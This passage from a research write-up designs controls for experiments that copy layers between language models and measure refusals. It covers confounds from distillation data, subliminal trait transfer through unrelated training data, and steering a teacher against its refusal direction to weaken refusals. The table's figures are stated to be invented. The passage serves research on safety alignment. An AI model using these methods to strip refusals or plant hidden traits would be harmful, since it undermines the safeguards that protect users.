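The basic control is to train the unmodified recipient on the same donor answers as the hybrid. If it then refuses as often as the hybrid, the copied layers were not needed. A second control replaces the donor's answers with answers from a model that lacks the trait, because training can change refusals whichever model wrote the answers. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken a student's refusals.

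Combining the two controls gives four models. The refusal rates in this table are invented.

| Layers copied from donor? | Training answers written by | Refusal rate, case A (%) | Refusal rate, case B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | unmodified recipient | 10 | 10 |
| No | donor | 40 | 15 |
| Yes | unmodified recipient | 15 | 15 |
| Yes | donor | 45 | 45 |

Testing only the last model would give 45% in both cases. In case A, the donor's answers account for 30 of the 35 added points and the layers for 5. In case B, the answers and the layers each add only 5 points alone, and most of the increase requires both. Case B could easily occur, because copying layers makes the recipient more like the donor, which may help it learn more from the donor's answers.

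Dubiński and colleagues tested the data half of this design on a letter-counting task. They trained one student on answers to 11,000 unrelated prompts, written by a teacher that was good at counting letters. They trained another on the original model's answers to the same prompts, with the same settings and random seed. The first student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while the second's ended at 26.6%.

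The hybrid and the control should also train the same weights. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher told to love cats. A student that could update all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, while one restricted to the smallest possible LoRA update did so 87% of the time, each at its best learning rate. An experimenter who freezes the copied layers in the hybrid should therefore freeze the layers at the same positions in the control. Otherwise the control could acquire more or less of the trait from the data than the hybrid does, for reasons unrelated to the copying.

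Counting only refusals could miss some of what the data passed on. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher trait and experimental setting, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. A teacher's refusals might likewise lead to more warnings, more evasive answers or more over-refusal in the student, so the experimenter should measure these in all four models.

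*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) steers a teacher against its refusal direction, which weakens its refusals by an adjustable amount. This method would make the comparison more informative. Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, an experimenter could copy layers from the unsteered donor and use the steered one to write the training answers. The layers and the data would then push the hybrid's refusals in opposite directions.

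No layer-transfer study appears to have run the control without copied layers, though many of these studies did not need it. For example, Zong and colleagues tested their hybrids without further training, so the hybrids' refusals cannot have come from the donor's text. Al-Zuraiqi trained models after inserting layers, but on ordinary text.
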